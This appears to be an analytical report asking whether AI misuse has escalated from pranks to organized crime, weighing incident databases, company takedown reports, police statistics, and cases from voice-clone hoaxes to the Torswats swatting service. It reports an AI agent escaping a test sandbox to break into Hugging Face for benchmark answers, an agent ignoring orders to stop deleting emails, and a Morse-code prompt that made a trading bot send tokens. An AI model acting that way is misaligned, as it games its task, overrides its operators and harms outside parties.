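# Have AI Misuse Incidents Escalated from Pranks to Organized Campaigns?

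## What would count as escalation, and which records could show it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to harm, deceive or intrude on other people. It includes teenagers making fake nude pictures of classmates, callers cloning a relative's voice to ask for money, governments filling social media with invented commentators, and criminals having a chatbot write their malicious code. People did versions of all this before generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video, but since about 2022 doing it convincingly has taken far less money and skill.

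Volunteers and researchers log incidents from the news, AI companies publish reports on users they have banned, security firms describe attacks on their customers, and police forces tally complaints. The totals have mostly gone up. TIME wrote that reports of malicious actors using AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022.

The rise in reports can't settle whether AI misuse has moved from pranks to organized operations, as one popular reading holds, because reports can increase for reasons unrelated to organization. The difference matters because a school can handle a prank, while a standing criminal group is a matter for detectives and banks.

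### What a misuse incident is

A misuse incident is a recorded, though not necessarily proven, event in which a person deliberately used an AI system to harm, deceive or intrude on others. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set the rules for a large public archive of such events. They define an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and they warn that the database does not rule on every factual claim. Incident titles therefore often include "reportedly" or "purportedly", and the use of AI may itself be only alleged. In one of their examples of a near harm, a bank employee steps in when the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to send money.

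The word "deliberately" excludes a chatbot's errors. If a legal drafting tool invents a court case and a lawyer cites it in a filing, the AI system has done unintended damage, and Atherton and McGregor class the event as a failure. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody relies on it, they would usually not record an incident at all.

Intent is harder to judge when a case falls between accident and malice. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, places negligence and recklessness there and treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, a rule that is sensible here too. Hoffmann also separates misuse, where only the user means harm, from "harm by design", where the developer does too, as with apps built to undress women in photographs. The definition above covers both, since in both a person used the system to hurt someone.

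A breach in July 2026 falls just outside the definition, although it looked much like a crime. OpenAI was testing two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, on a benchmark that measures how well models exploit known software flaws. To see the models' full abilities, the company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. According to *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the agent escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to be isolated. It then broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test. It reached several credentials and some internal datasets.

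Experts disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thought it had simply cheated at its task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word was fair because the behavior went so far beyond what OpenAI intended. No user had directed the agent at Hugging Face. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI’s agent escaped its sandbox during a security test* (2026) reports that both companies concluded the breach arose in a controlled security test and was not a deliberate attack by a person. The breach was therefore a containment failure, but it would have been a misuse incident if an outsider had pointed the same agent at the same servers, even if the technical details were identical.

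The AI Incident Database automatically labels whether a human or an AI caused an event and whether the cause was intentional. Misuse is roughly the set of events labeled both human and intentional. The database's editors also group incidents under thematic headings, which can mix misuse with accidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) put a ransomware operation driven by a language model under the same heading as an AI agent that tried to delete a Meta employee's emails while she was ordering it to stop. Counting incidents by heading would therefore include some accidents as misuse.

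### Four levels of organization

Level of organization describes how the people behind a misuse incident are connected. It has four values, which one invented story can illustrate.

1. A single act by one person. A pupil clones the head teacher's voice and phones the local radio station to announce a snow day.
2. Many people imitating each other without coordination. The clip spreads, and within a month pupils at forty schools have made their own, most of them with the same free app. They have never spoken to one another.
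3. A tool or service sold to others. Someone sets up a bot that will fake any head teacher's voice for five dollars and takes orders from strangers.
4. A standing group with divided roles. One member collects recordings of teachers, another writes scripts, a third rings parents about an unpaid school trip, and a fourth moves the money.

Copycat incidents are easy to mistake for an organized campaign, because incidents at forty schools in a month look coordinated from outside. A paid service is easy to miss because each customer looks like a lone offender and the seller may never appear in the report.

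A campaign, unlike a level, is a series of linked acts with one aim, kept up over time, and one person can run one. Atherton's roundup lists a four-year catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager, reportedly with AI-generated images, but the entry's title doesn't show whether one person or several ran it. To fit the popular story, an organized campaign must both be sustained over time and involve people who divide the work or sell it.

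Escalation would mean that a growing share of misuse takes place at levels 3 and 4, or that particular people and methods have moved up to those levels from lower ones. If every kind of misuse became ten times as common, the world would be worse off, but that alone would not be escalation, because the mix would be the same.

Technical sophistication is a poor guide to escalation. The agent that broke into Hugging Face combined several vulnerabilities, but the incident had no perpetrator. The gang in the invented trip-money example needs only an app that any pupil can download. After reviewing more than 200 incidents, Hoffmann concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with what a model can do. One person directing twenty capable agents may get as much done as a gang, but would still be at level 1 because only one person is involved.

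The number of victims and the amount of harm are also misleading measures of organization. One pupil's clip can fool a whole town. In May 2026, according to an entry in Atherton's roundup, a user of the social network X sent a prompt in Morse code that led a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The entry's title mentions one user and one act. A gang with four specialists may fail on its first day because a bank clerk notices the fraud. The Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to rate how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts, also measures reach, so a lone operator can score high on it.

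### What each kind of record can show

Most misuse never reaches a public record. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe six stages between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI played a part, make a record that survives and pass it to somebody who will report it. The report then has to be picked up by a database and judged within scope. Deliberate harm is often lost at the early stages because "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported".

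Incident databases built from press reports cover every kind of misuse and many countries, and anyone can check the articles behind an entry. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) lists two weaknesses: they omit unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Attention-grabbing cases also crowd out dull ones, as Hoffmann notes, and misuse grabs more attention than most AI harm. The databases often can't show whether misuse was organized, because journalists usually find the victim rather than the perpetrators, and write "scammers" whether the crime was the work of a gang or one man.

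Press-based counts of AI incidents may be a poor guide to trends, judging by a check on self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports month by month with the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.123, or 0.199 after allowing for late press coverage. The database held between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, so chance would weaken the correlation even if press coverage tracked collisions well. Still, crashes happen in public and companies must report them by law. I see little reason to expect press counts to track misuse any better when the perpetrators are trying to hide it.

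Journalists also draw on the databases. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" in a blog post, and four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale, crediting a "study". Such coverage tends to prompt more coverage, and a database that collects news stories will grow as a result.

Takedown reports are companies' published accounts of users or networks they have banned and what those users were doing. Because a company can read the prompts, link accounts that one person or office controls, and sometimes catch an operation before it reaches its targets, these reports are among the best evidence available on divided roles. However, a company can see only what happens on its own products, so it would miss an attacker who runs an open model on a private machine. The totals also depend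 on how hard companies look. As *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out, firms that invest more in detection find more violations, and their criteria can change over time. Companies also choose which cases to describe, and an organized network makes a better case study than a teenager's prank. Atherton and McGregor rightly warn that institutional sources can be authoritative about what an institution did and self-protective about who was responsible.

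Security firms that publish threat intelligence draw on evidence from victims' networks and the attackers' servers and code. Many follow the same hacking groups for years, so they can often tell that a group was active before it used AI. They know less about the AI itself and may have to infer its use from the style of a script or from files left behind. They also sell protection against the threats they describe. Their reports can also be wrong. Atherton's roundup includes an entry on a security firm whose AI-assisted threat report allegedly led to a service called MeetingTV having its domains blocked.

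Police statistics cover many cases and record the money lost in roughly the same way each year, but they depend on what victims notice. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints linked to AI in 2025, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau said the true number could be higher. A victim who never suspected that a caller's voice was synthetic would not have mentioned AI. Complaints also seldom reveal how many people were behind a theft, so these figures are mainly useful for judging the scale of harm.

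Regulators will not supply the missing records soon. Mengesha and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but does not require their publication. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only extreme harms and a handful of leading developers. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction specifically required reports of AI incidents.

### Four explanations of a rising record

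Suppose a record contains more organized misuse this year than last. Four explanations could account for it.

| Explanation | What is happening, if it is right | What the records should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | Nuisance misuse itself develops into organized misuse | The same people, accounts, code or tricks at a low level first and a higher one later | Organized use of a method as early as amateur use, or no link between them |
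| Adoption | Groups already organized before generative AI take it up | Groups older than their use of AI, after the same targets as before | Groups that formed around an AI tool |
| General growth | Misuse increases at every level at once | All four levels rising at similar rates | A lasting shift in the share of each level |
| Recording change | People detect, report or file incidents in new ways | Jumps that coincide with a new category, team, law or search, and appear in one record only | Independent records rising together while their methods stay fixed |

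The choice between progression and adoption matters most for forecasting. If pranks grow into organized crime, a wave of pranks is an early warning, and stopping pranksters early would prevent later crime. If established gangs and intelligence services are picking up a new tool, the number of pranks gives little warning, and an analyst should watch those groups instead. Some cases will be mixed. When an established fraud ring copies a voice trick from schoolchildren, the trick has moved up the levels but the children have not. I would record both facts rather than classify the case as only progression or only adoption.

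The number of people using AI has grown so fast that this growth probably always explains part of any rise in incidents. The usual correction is to divide incidents by use. Mengesha and colleagues did this for chatbot conversations in which US users sought support over suicide or self-harm. They estimated that bad responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from about 60% to about a third. When they tried the same method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the result was "unclassifiable", because nobody knows how many attacks people attempt. Rates of misuse therefore mostly can't be calculated, and dates, identities and the mix of levels are better evidence of escalation.

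A change in what gets recorded can look like a change in misuse. The FBI's 2025 report was the first in its complaint center's 25 years to include a section on AI, so the sudden appearance of AI fraud in that series marks when the counting began. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes a cluster of incidents from Kosovo, partly because Atherton noticed fake election videos there and went back through local coverage to see what the database had missed. Some of those events dated from the previous year, so sorting the entries by filing date would make them look like a crisis in the summer of 2026.

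Some changes in how incidents are recorded would make misuse falsely appear to escalate from pranks to gangs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. If editors lose interest in snow-day hoaxes sooner than in international fraud rings, the recorded incidents will look increasingly organized even though lone acts continue at the same pace. Selective takedown reports would have the same effect. A shift in the mix of levels therefore needs support from a second kind of record, compiled differently.

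### Questions to put to every case

- Did a person intend the harm, and what is the evidence that AI was involved at all?
- At which level were the people organized, and does that rest on names, roles and payments or only on the size of the operation? Where there is no evidence the level is unknown. Treating unknowns as lone acts would manufacture escalation as reporting improves.
- Was it a campaign, with linked acts and one aim over time, or a burst of imitation?
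- When did the group form, and when did it begin to use AI?
- Had the same method appeared earlier at a lower level, and does anything tie the two together, such as an account, a piece of code or a customer list?
- How much uplift did AI give, meaning how much faster, wider or deeper could these people work than without it?
- Who produced the record, what could they observe, and what did they stand to gain from publishing it?
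- Would the same event have entered the same record two years earlier?

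## What the incident databases count

Three projects supply most of the figures that journalists and officials quote about AI incidents. Human editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID) from press reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an automated news monitor called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to label every entry in the AIID and gathers no incidents of its own. The three projects therefore draw on only two collections, both consisting almost entirely of events that journalists chose to cover.

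### Who decides what is an incident

The AIID began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Now anyone can submit a report, people review it, and people and machines classify it, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk by the database's founder (McGregor, 2026). A report is usually a news article, and an incident is the event it covers. The editors file all reports about one event under a single number. Abraham and colleagues counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the database in October 2025, or between four and five reports per incident. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, describes a tight budget and a search for corporate sponsors, so the number of entries depends partly on how much editing the project can afford.

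Editors of incident databases have to judge where one incident stops and the next begins, which is harder when the misuse is organized. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that disinformation campaigns run for months, change form and cross borders. The database's editors give an episode its own entry if the press has covered it in enough detail, as with a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. If journalists have described only the broader campaign, one entry covers all of it, as with Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine. A campaign may therefore have one entry or a dozen, depending on how reporters covered it.

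Fraud entries vary just as much in size. Atherton's roundup of new entries for November 2025 to January 2026 lists deepfake advertisements that defrauded 5,000 Swedish investors and a cloned-voice scam that took about $1,080 from a playschool owner in Indore, India. Each counts as one incident. If one firm replaced a hundred freelance scammers and cheated the same victims, the number of entries could fall.

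The OECD has taken people out of the daily decision. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process starts with Event Registry, a news service that handles more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". Software then does the following:

1. It retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
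2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where harm could plausibly follow, and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes whichever label most of its articles received.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and descriptive labels from three articles in different outlets.
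5. The software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and o3-mini judges whether any of them describes the same event.

The OECD's incident monitor runs once a day on events between one and four days old. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to enter the monitor as separate events, so a story that stays in the news for a month can count more than once.

The monitor's list for September 2026 appears to split one Anthropic announcement into two entries, and it combines two unrelated events in another. An entry for September 10 covers Anthropic's blocking of weapons and cyberattack work by several groups, including a cell in Yemen. The entry for September 11 covers the use of Anthropic's Claude models by hostile groups, including Yemen's Houthis. An entry for September 4 combines the Hugging Face breach, which took place in July, with a copyright lawsuit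 against OpenAI and Microsoft.

Hazards are a bigger problem for counting misuse. The OECD's *AIM* list has about 17,048 "incidents & hazards". The hazards include events with no perpetrator or victim, such as a speech in which the chief executive of the Australian bank ANZ worried about job losses, and an argument between a cryptocurrency founder and an investor over whether AI will crash Bitcoin.

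The MIT tracker's labels come from a language-model pipeline built by a firm called Arcola AI. The model reads the press reports attached to each AIID entry and records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, whether the system was already in use, and the category of risk. It also assigns a risk level under the European Union's AI Act and scores severity for ten kinds of harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other, and it advises readers to treat the trends as indicative. This agreement shows that the model classifies the articles competently, but the labels can't include facts the reporter never found, and in misuse cases those usually include who did it.

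### Why 2025 has more than one total

The AIID's yearly totals stayed below 100 until 2022 and have risen steeply since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. RockCyber's *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends* (2026), a security firm's digest of the published figures, puts the previous year's rise at 56.4%. TechRound reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, counted 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database.

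The gap of 16 probably arose because the copies were taken on different days. A footnote in the AI Index warns that the AIID's totals keep changing, including those for past years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) repeats the warning. Editors keep finding incidents from 2025 long after the year has ended, so a later copy will usually contain more of them.

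Abraham and colleagues measured an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving cars. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for misuse, but there is no obvious reason to expect a shorter delay. A victim of fraud may take months to realize what happened, and longer to tell a reporter.

Counting entries by the date the editors created them would produce yet another series. The roundups that Atherton publishes every three months give the ranges of new incident numbers:

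| Period in which editors added the entries | New entries |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

This series is nearly flat for nine months and then jumps by 36%. Anyone who read it as a record of events would conclude that something dramatic happened in the summer of 2026.

Stanford's AI Index reported 233 incidents for 2024 in its 2025 edition and repeated that number in its 2026 edition. Between the two editions, the AIID's editors added at least seven incidents from 2024 in the winter batch alone. Unless an equal number of 2024 entries dropped out, the Index compared a current count for 2025 with an outdated one for 2024, which would slightly exaggerate the growth.

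Many of the steepest trends start in 2022, which is also a doubtful base year. According to a student analysis of the AIID cited by RockCyber, new entries dipped that year because of a limit on collection rather than a real decline in incidents. TIME published an eightfold rise in reports of malicious use measured from 2022. If the editors missed an unusual number of cases that year, some of the rise comes from a starting count that was too low.

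The OECD's monitor logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, excluding hazards, which is more than the AIID holds for all of 2025. Stanford HAI notes that the two databases track incidents differently but both show a sharp increase. Both depend on the news, however, which weakens the corroboration. In November 2024, the OECD also replaced an older machine-learning classifier with language models, and it has been relabeling earlier entries to match. Until that work is complete, any difference between its 2023 and 2026 counts may partly reflect the change in classifier.

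The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though their number has risen. Both can be true if newspapers have expanded their AI coverage faster than their coverage of AI going wrong. AIID editor Daniel Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media attention (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

### The growing share of deliberate harm

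The mix of incidents is more useful than the total for testing whether misuse has escalated. In the MIT tracker, the share of AIID incidents with an intentional cause rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the pipeline labeled about half of all incidents in the dataset intentional. "Malicious actors" is the tracker's largest broad risk category, and the vast majority of its incidents are fraud.

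Cybernews classified 132 of the 346 entries for 2025 (38%) as fraud, and 107 of those relied on deepfakes.

The MIT scheme also places cyberattacks under malicious actors. If fraud takes up most of that category, cyberattacks can be only a small part of it. The repository's published summaries give no percentage, but Atherton's groupings allow an estimate. Of the 109 entries that the editors added between February and April 2026, Atherton put five under cybersecurity and model misuse and 22 under scams. The next roundup has 148 entries, 11 of them under a heading that combines cybersecurity with AI agents that went wrong. Judging by their titles, six of the 11 involved a deliberate attacker. Hacking and similar attacks therefore account for about 5% of new entries in the first batch and 4% in the second.

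Press-based databases will undercount hacking relative to fraud even if their editors do everything right, so their counts don't measure how much hacking AI assists. A deepfake advertisement has to reach the public to work, so anyone can notice it and send it to a fact-checker. A company that suffers a break-in may never learn that the intruder used a language model, and if it does, it has reasons to keep quiet.

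The rise in the intentional share also has more than one possible cause, since the share can go up either because reports of deliberate harm increase or because reports of other incidents fall. Before 2023, Booth reports, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content-moderation algorithms were among the systems that appeared most often in the database. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Part of that change is surely real, since convincing deepfakes used to be hard to make. But a newspaper that once covered every robotaxi mishap may now cover only the bad ones, which would raise the intentional share even if deliberate harm had not increased.

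The categories that the MIT tracker reports as rising have also changed. An earlier version listed both fraud and false or misleading information as categories whose share had clearly risen since 2022. The current list of findings includes only fraud, and Booth wrote in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated misinformation had decreased in 2025. The finding about fraud appears in both versions, which is a point in its favor.

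The MIT AI Risk Repository counted 10 incidents with a high national-security impact in 2023 and 29 in 2024. This increase is weak evidence of more organized activity, because the numbers are small and the impact score measures harm, which is a poor guide to whether an incident was organized.

Intent is generally a poor proxy for organization. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate and a compound full of scammers both act deliberately, and MIT's pipeline would label both "human" and "intentional".

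### One batch, sorted by date

The entries that the AIID's editors added between May and July 2026 can be used to test how far a count of new entries can mislead. Atherton warns that the batch's clusters partly reflect what the editors researched in those months and should not be used to measure how often harms occurred. The largest group is "AI-enabled scams, impersonation, and fraud infrastructure", with 27 entries. All but four of the entries have an incident date as well as a number. The table uses these dates to show when the incidents took place, both for the 27 frauds and for all 148 entries.

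| When the event happened | Fraud entries | All entries |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 11 | 56 |
| January to April 2026 | 4 | 35 |
| 2025 | 9 | 41 |
| 2024 | 1 | 4 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 1 | 8 |
| No date given | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** | **148** |

Only 11 of the 27 frauds, about 41%, fall within the three months, a share similar to the 38% for the whole batch. Reporting all 27 as early-summer frauds would be wrong for more than half of them. The count of 11 is also too low, because editors will keep finding cases from those months for a year or more.

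Some of the dates look imprecise. Six of the 26 dated frauds fall on the first day of a month, where chance would put about one, probably because the editors knew only the month. One entry, about a self-employed father in Somerset who lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of the consumer adviser Martin Lewis, is dated January 1, 2020. That date looks like a placeholder for the whole year, and the year itself may be wrong. Giving each incident a single date is most misleading for long campaigns. For example, the four-year catfishing of a Welsh teenager is listed under July 13, 2026.

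Late entries also change the yearly totals unevenly. The batch contains 41 incidents from 2025 but only four from 2024, and Stanford's count almost certainly predates them. Adding them would raise the 2025 total from 362 to 403 and the 2024 total from 233 to 237, increasing the growth between the two years from 55% to 70%. Their absence probably makes the published series understate recent growth in recorded incidents. However, Stanford apparently has not updated its 2024 figure, which inflates growth. Determining which effect is larger would require recounting both years on the same day.

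Comparing one batch with the next is also unreliable. Fraud entries rose from 22 in the February to April batch to 27 in the May to July batch, but their share of new entries fell from 20% to 18%. Political entries rose from 16 to 25, but 14 of the 25 belong to the Kosovo cluster, which is partly a product of Atherton's search of the local press. Without that cluster, political entries fell to 11. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the editors were also running concentrated searches of Balkan news sources during the earlier period.

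The Kosovo search was good archival practice because it found real incidents that the international press had mostly ignored. But such searches make the database grow fastest in areas that have recently interested an editor, so a forecast made by fitting a curve to the totals partly reflects what editors chose to look for.

### Studies that try to see past the counts

In 2024 a team led by Nahema Marchal at Google DeepMind collected about 200 reported cases of generative-AI misuse from January 2023 to March 2024 and sorted them by tactic. Their paper, *Generative AI Misuse*, distinguishes tactics that exploit what a system is built to do, such as imitating a face or writing persuasive text, from tactics that attack the system itself, for instance with prompts that defeat its safeguards. Most of the cases were of the first kind and required little technical skill. Impersonating people and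 faking evidence were among the most common tactics, and the usual aims were to sway opinion, commit fraud or make money.

That study is now mainly useful as a baseline. Its cases end in early 2024, before coding agents could carry out much of a break-in, and it covers too short a period to show a trend. Its best-known finding is also weaker evidence about escalation than people tend to assume, because criminal syndicates use unskilled tactics too.

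In a more ambitious attempt in 2026, Abraham and colleagues used the AIID's deepfake incidents to examine whether such incidents were rising faster than the use of deepfake tools and public interest in the subject. Since nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, they estimated tool use from the number of stars, roughly bookmarks, given to eight leading open-source deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months. They then used a statistical model to compare monthly incident counts with this estimate, adjusting for how often people searched Google for the word "deepfake", and an algorithm to look for abrupt changes over time.

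Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents had shifted to a new pattern, which they describe as irreversible, whereas self-driving incidents had moved through cycles of crisis and recovery. The result suggests that the rise in deepfake incidents was more than a burst of publicity. The GitHub measure is the weakest part of the study. Many people who make deepfakes use a phone app or a paid website and have never visited GitHub, so a boom in easy commercial services would appear in the model as a rise in the danger of each tool. They acknowledge the limits of their method and call the quantitative results indicative. McGregor, who worked on the study, told the May 2026 workshop that estimating current incident levels from such data is possible "but also super hard".

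The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyzes the OECD's own monitor and divides the coverage into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. Some themes take a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others are in decline. These trends measure what the media report. Like MIT's risk categories, the themes don't show who is behind the misuse, since a theme such as synthetic media can include both a school prank and the work of a state propaganda unit.

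### Which explanations the counts can separate

None of the three projects lists level of organization among its published fields. The AIID records alleged developers, deployers and harmed parties. Its two most prominent classification schemes cover the type of harm and the technical cause of failure, and at the time of Paeth and colleagues' study each had been applied to only about 200 of more than 750 incidents. The scheme for technical causes also fits misuse badly, because a successful deepfake scam involves no technical failure. The OECD's labels include industry, type of harm, affected groups and how autonomously the system acted. MIT's labels distinguish humans from AI and deliberate acts from accidents, but not individuals from groups.

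The text of an entry sometimes includes this information. An OECD entry from September 2026 describes a Taiwanese romance-scam syndicate and the arrest of 57 people. A reader would put the case at level 4, but a search of the OECD's labels would not distinguish it from a scam run by one person.

The titles of the 27 fraud entries give an idea of what hand-coding would yield. Four mention a racket, a network or a platform serving scammers. The other 23 have to count as unknown because they identify no organization, usually because the title says only "scammers" or describes the fake video without its maker. The four that mention organization date from April 2024, October 2025, April 2026 and June 2026, and the earliest is older than every other dated fraud in the batch except the doubtful one from Somerset. Four cases are too few to settle the question, but they don't support the idea that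 organized fraud arrived after the amateur kind.

These databases provide stronger evidence for recording change than for the other three explanations. The Kosovo search, the limit on collection in 2022 and the OECD's switch of classifier are all documented cases. The databases can't show how much of the overall rise recording change explains, because nobody has had the same editors search a fixed sample of news sources with the same effort every year.

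General growth is harder to test because the databases record no levels to compare. MIT's figures do count against a looser version of the idea, that AI incidents of all kinds simply grow along with AI use. Deliberate harm's share of the record has grown five years in a row, and fraud's share has grown over the same period. That would be surprising if the only changes were more AI and more reporters writing about it.

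Distinguishing progression from adoption is not possible from any count of incidents, because it requires names, accounts and the age of the group, and incident titles almost never include these details.

Unlike totals, a single entry can show that a method was in use by a certain date. One entry from the winter batch records that India's ruling party, the BJP, used deepfake videos of the politician Manoj Tiwari to court voters in the Delhi election of February 2020. A large, long-established organization was therefore using the technique well before cheap generators made it widely available, which fits adoption better than progression. The editors filed the case almost six years after the vote, so a search of the database a few months earlier would have missed it.

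## Hoaxes and prank calls made with AI

Unlike incident totals, dated cases can show whether a prankster moved on to crime or lost interest, provided the people behind them are known. The popular story of escalation begins with hoaxes, most of which make no money for their makers.

### The fakes of 2023

In January 2023 a start-up called ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning tool to the public. The tool could read any typed text aloud in a person's voice, given a short recording of that person. Within days, anonymous users of the message board 4chan were posting clips of celebrities apparently making racist and violent remarks. In one, the actress Emma Watson seemed to read from *Mein Kampf*. ElevenLabs responded by restricting cloning to paying customers.

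The clip-makers shared a forum and a tool, but there is no sign that anyone directed them. Some voice-clone trolling soon became more personal. By February, according to Vice, someone was harassing voice actors by having an AI program read out their home addresses. Vice does not connect that person with the celebrity clips, so there is no evidence that any particular prankster moved on to this crueler use of the technology.

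On May 22, 2023, a fake picture of smoke rising from an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several accounts with paid verification badges shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dipped about 0.3%, then recovered within minutes after the local fire department said there had been no explosion. Nobody has publicly identified the maker, who may have wanted to amuse friends or to move share prices.

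A year later, Finley (2024) reported in *Disgruntled high school athletic director uses AI to clone principal’s voice* that Maryland police had accused the athletic director of framing the principal as a racist with a fake recording. As on 4chan, the recording put offensive words in a cloned voice, but this time one man had allegedly targeted someone he knew.

### Fakes that bring out the police

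In the autumn of 2025, a trend spread on TikTok in which people used image generators to add a scruffy stranger to a picture of their own kitchen or bedroom, sent it to a parent or partner, and posted the alarmed reply. Atherton lists an incident dated October 5 in which home-intruder videos, purportedly made with AI, allegedly led to dozens of police call-outs in the Netherlands. The callers were presumably frightened relatives who believed the videos.

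An incident in St. Petersburg, Florida, dated two days later, also involved a fake "homeless man." According to Atherton, an image of him generated with ChatGPT featured in false reports of burglary and sexual battery. The Dutch videos fooled families, who then called the police in good faith, whereas the false reports in Florida went directly to the police. This was more serious than a prank, but nothing about it suggests that the people involved were better organized.

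Similar hoaxes continued through 2026. In January, a purportedly AI-generated image prompted an emergency investigation of a nonexistent fire at Orlando West High School in South Africa. In April, another such image reportedly misled authorities in Daejeon, South Korea, as they searched for an escaped wolf named Neukgu.

There were at least three more hoaxes in August. A man in Singapore allegedly used Google's Gemini to make a picture of a saltwater crocodile at Pandan Reservoir and sent it to a colleague, presumably as a joke. The picture set off a search, and he could face ten years in prison, according to TechSpot's *A man could face a decade in prison* (2026). A Maryland woman who used AI to fake a home invasion will pay $1,000 to the county police, according to WCBM's *North Bethesda woman to pay $1K to police* (2026).

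The third August hoax was a craze for fake crime-scene pictures of Dr. Seuss's Cat in the Hat. So many circulated that police forces in the UK and Ireland had to issue formal denials, according to gen-ai.news' *Photos of ‘Cat in the Hat Serial Killer’ Are AI-Generated, Police Say* (2026). In late November, Dunmire's *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns among police* (2026) reported on a fabricated picture of a collapsed bridge near Wyoming, a city in Michigan.

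The fakes of 2023 mostly relied on famous voices and a famous building. Many later ones show something that could happen on an ordinary street, which makes them harder to disprove. A fire department could dismiss the Pentagon explosion with one message because many people there could see that nothing had happened, but if a caller has a photograph of a stranger in a child's bedroom, someone has to go and check.

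### Torswats, from prank to price list

Swatting means making a false emergency call so that armed police rush to a victim's home, school or workplace. Police responding to these calls have killed at least one victim. Alan Filion, a teenager in Lancaster, California, began swatting for his own amusement and later did it for customers under the name Torswats.

In a post of January 19, 2023, quoted in the Justice Department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*, he boasted that his first swatting had been "2 to 3 years ago" and that he had decided "6-9 months ago" to "turn it into a business". That roughly dates the first call to between early 2020 and early 2021, and the start of the business to between April and July 2022. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024), which charged him, gives his age as 17 in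 October 2024. He was 18 when a judge sentenced him the following February, so he must have been 15 when he started charging for calls.

Vice found the service on the messaging app Telegram in April 2023. It charged $75 to close a school and $50 for an "extreme swatting", in which the police would supposedly handcuff the victim and search the house. It offered returning customers a discount, negotiated prices for famous targets, and took payment in cryptocurrency. The Justice Department confirms that Filion advertised swatting for a fee but gives no amounts, so the prices come only from Vice's reporting.

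The channel held at least 35 recordings of calls, and all but two appeared to use a synthetic voice. Most used the same male-sounding voice. The caller could change the words in close to real time and so answer an operator's questions. In February 2023, the caller used the voice to tell police in Dubuque, Iowa, that there were explosives inside Hempstead High School. The school locked down, and officers searched it and found nothing.

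Prosecutors charged a local 16-year-old who had allegedly ordered the threats. The press reports that Vice matched to the recordings mentioned neither Torswats nor a computer-generated voice. Anyone classifying the Dubuque case from those reports would have seen a teenager acting alone to threaten his school, when he was allegedly the customer of a service that also had targets in Virginia, Texas and California.

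From about August 2022 to January 2024, Filion made more than 375 swatting and threat calls, or roughly 22 a month. If he had sold every call at the price for a school closure, he would have made about $28,000. He probably earned less, because he made calls for recreation as well as profit. When Filion pleaded guilty, Paul Abbate, then the FBI's deputy director, said only that Filion had "attempted to profit", according to the Justice Department.

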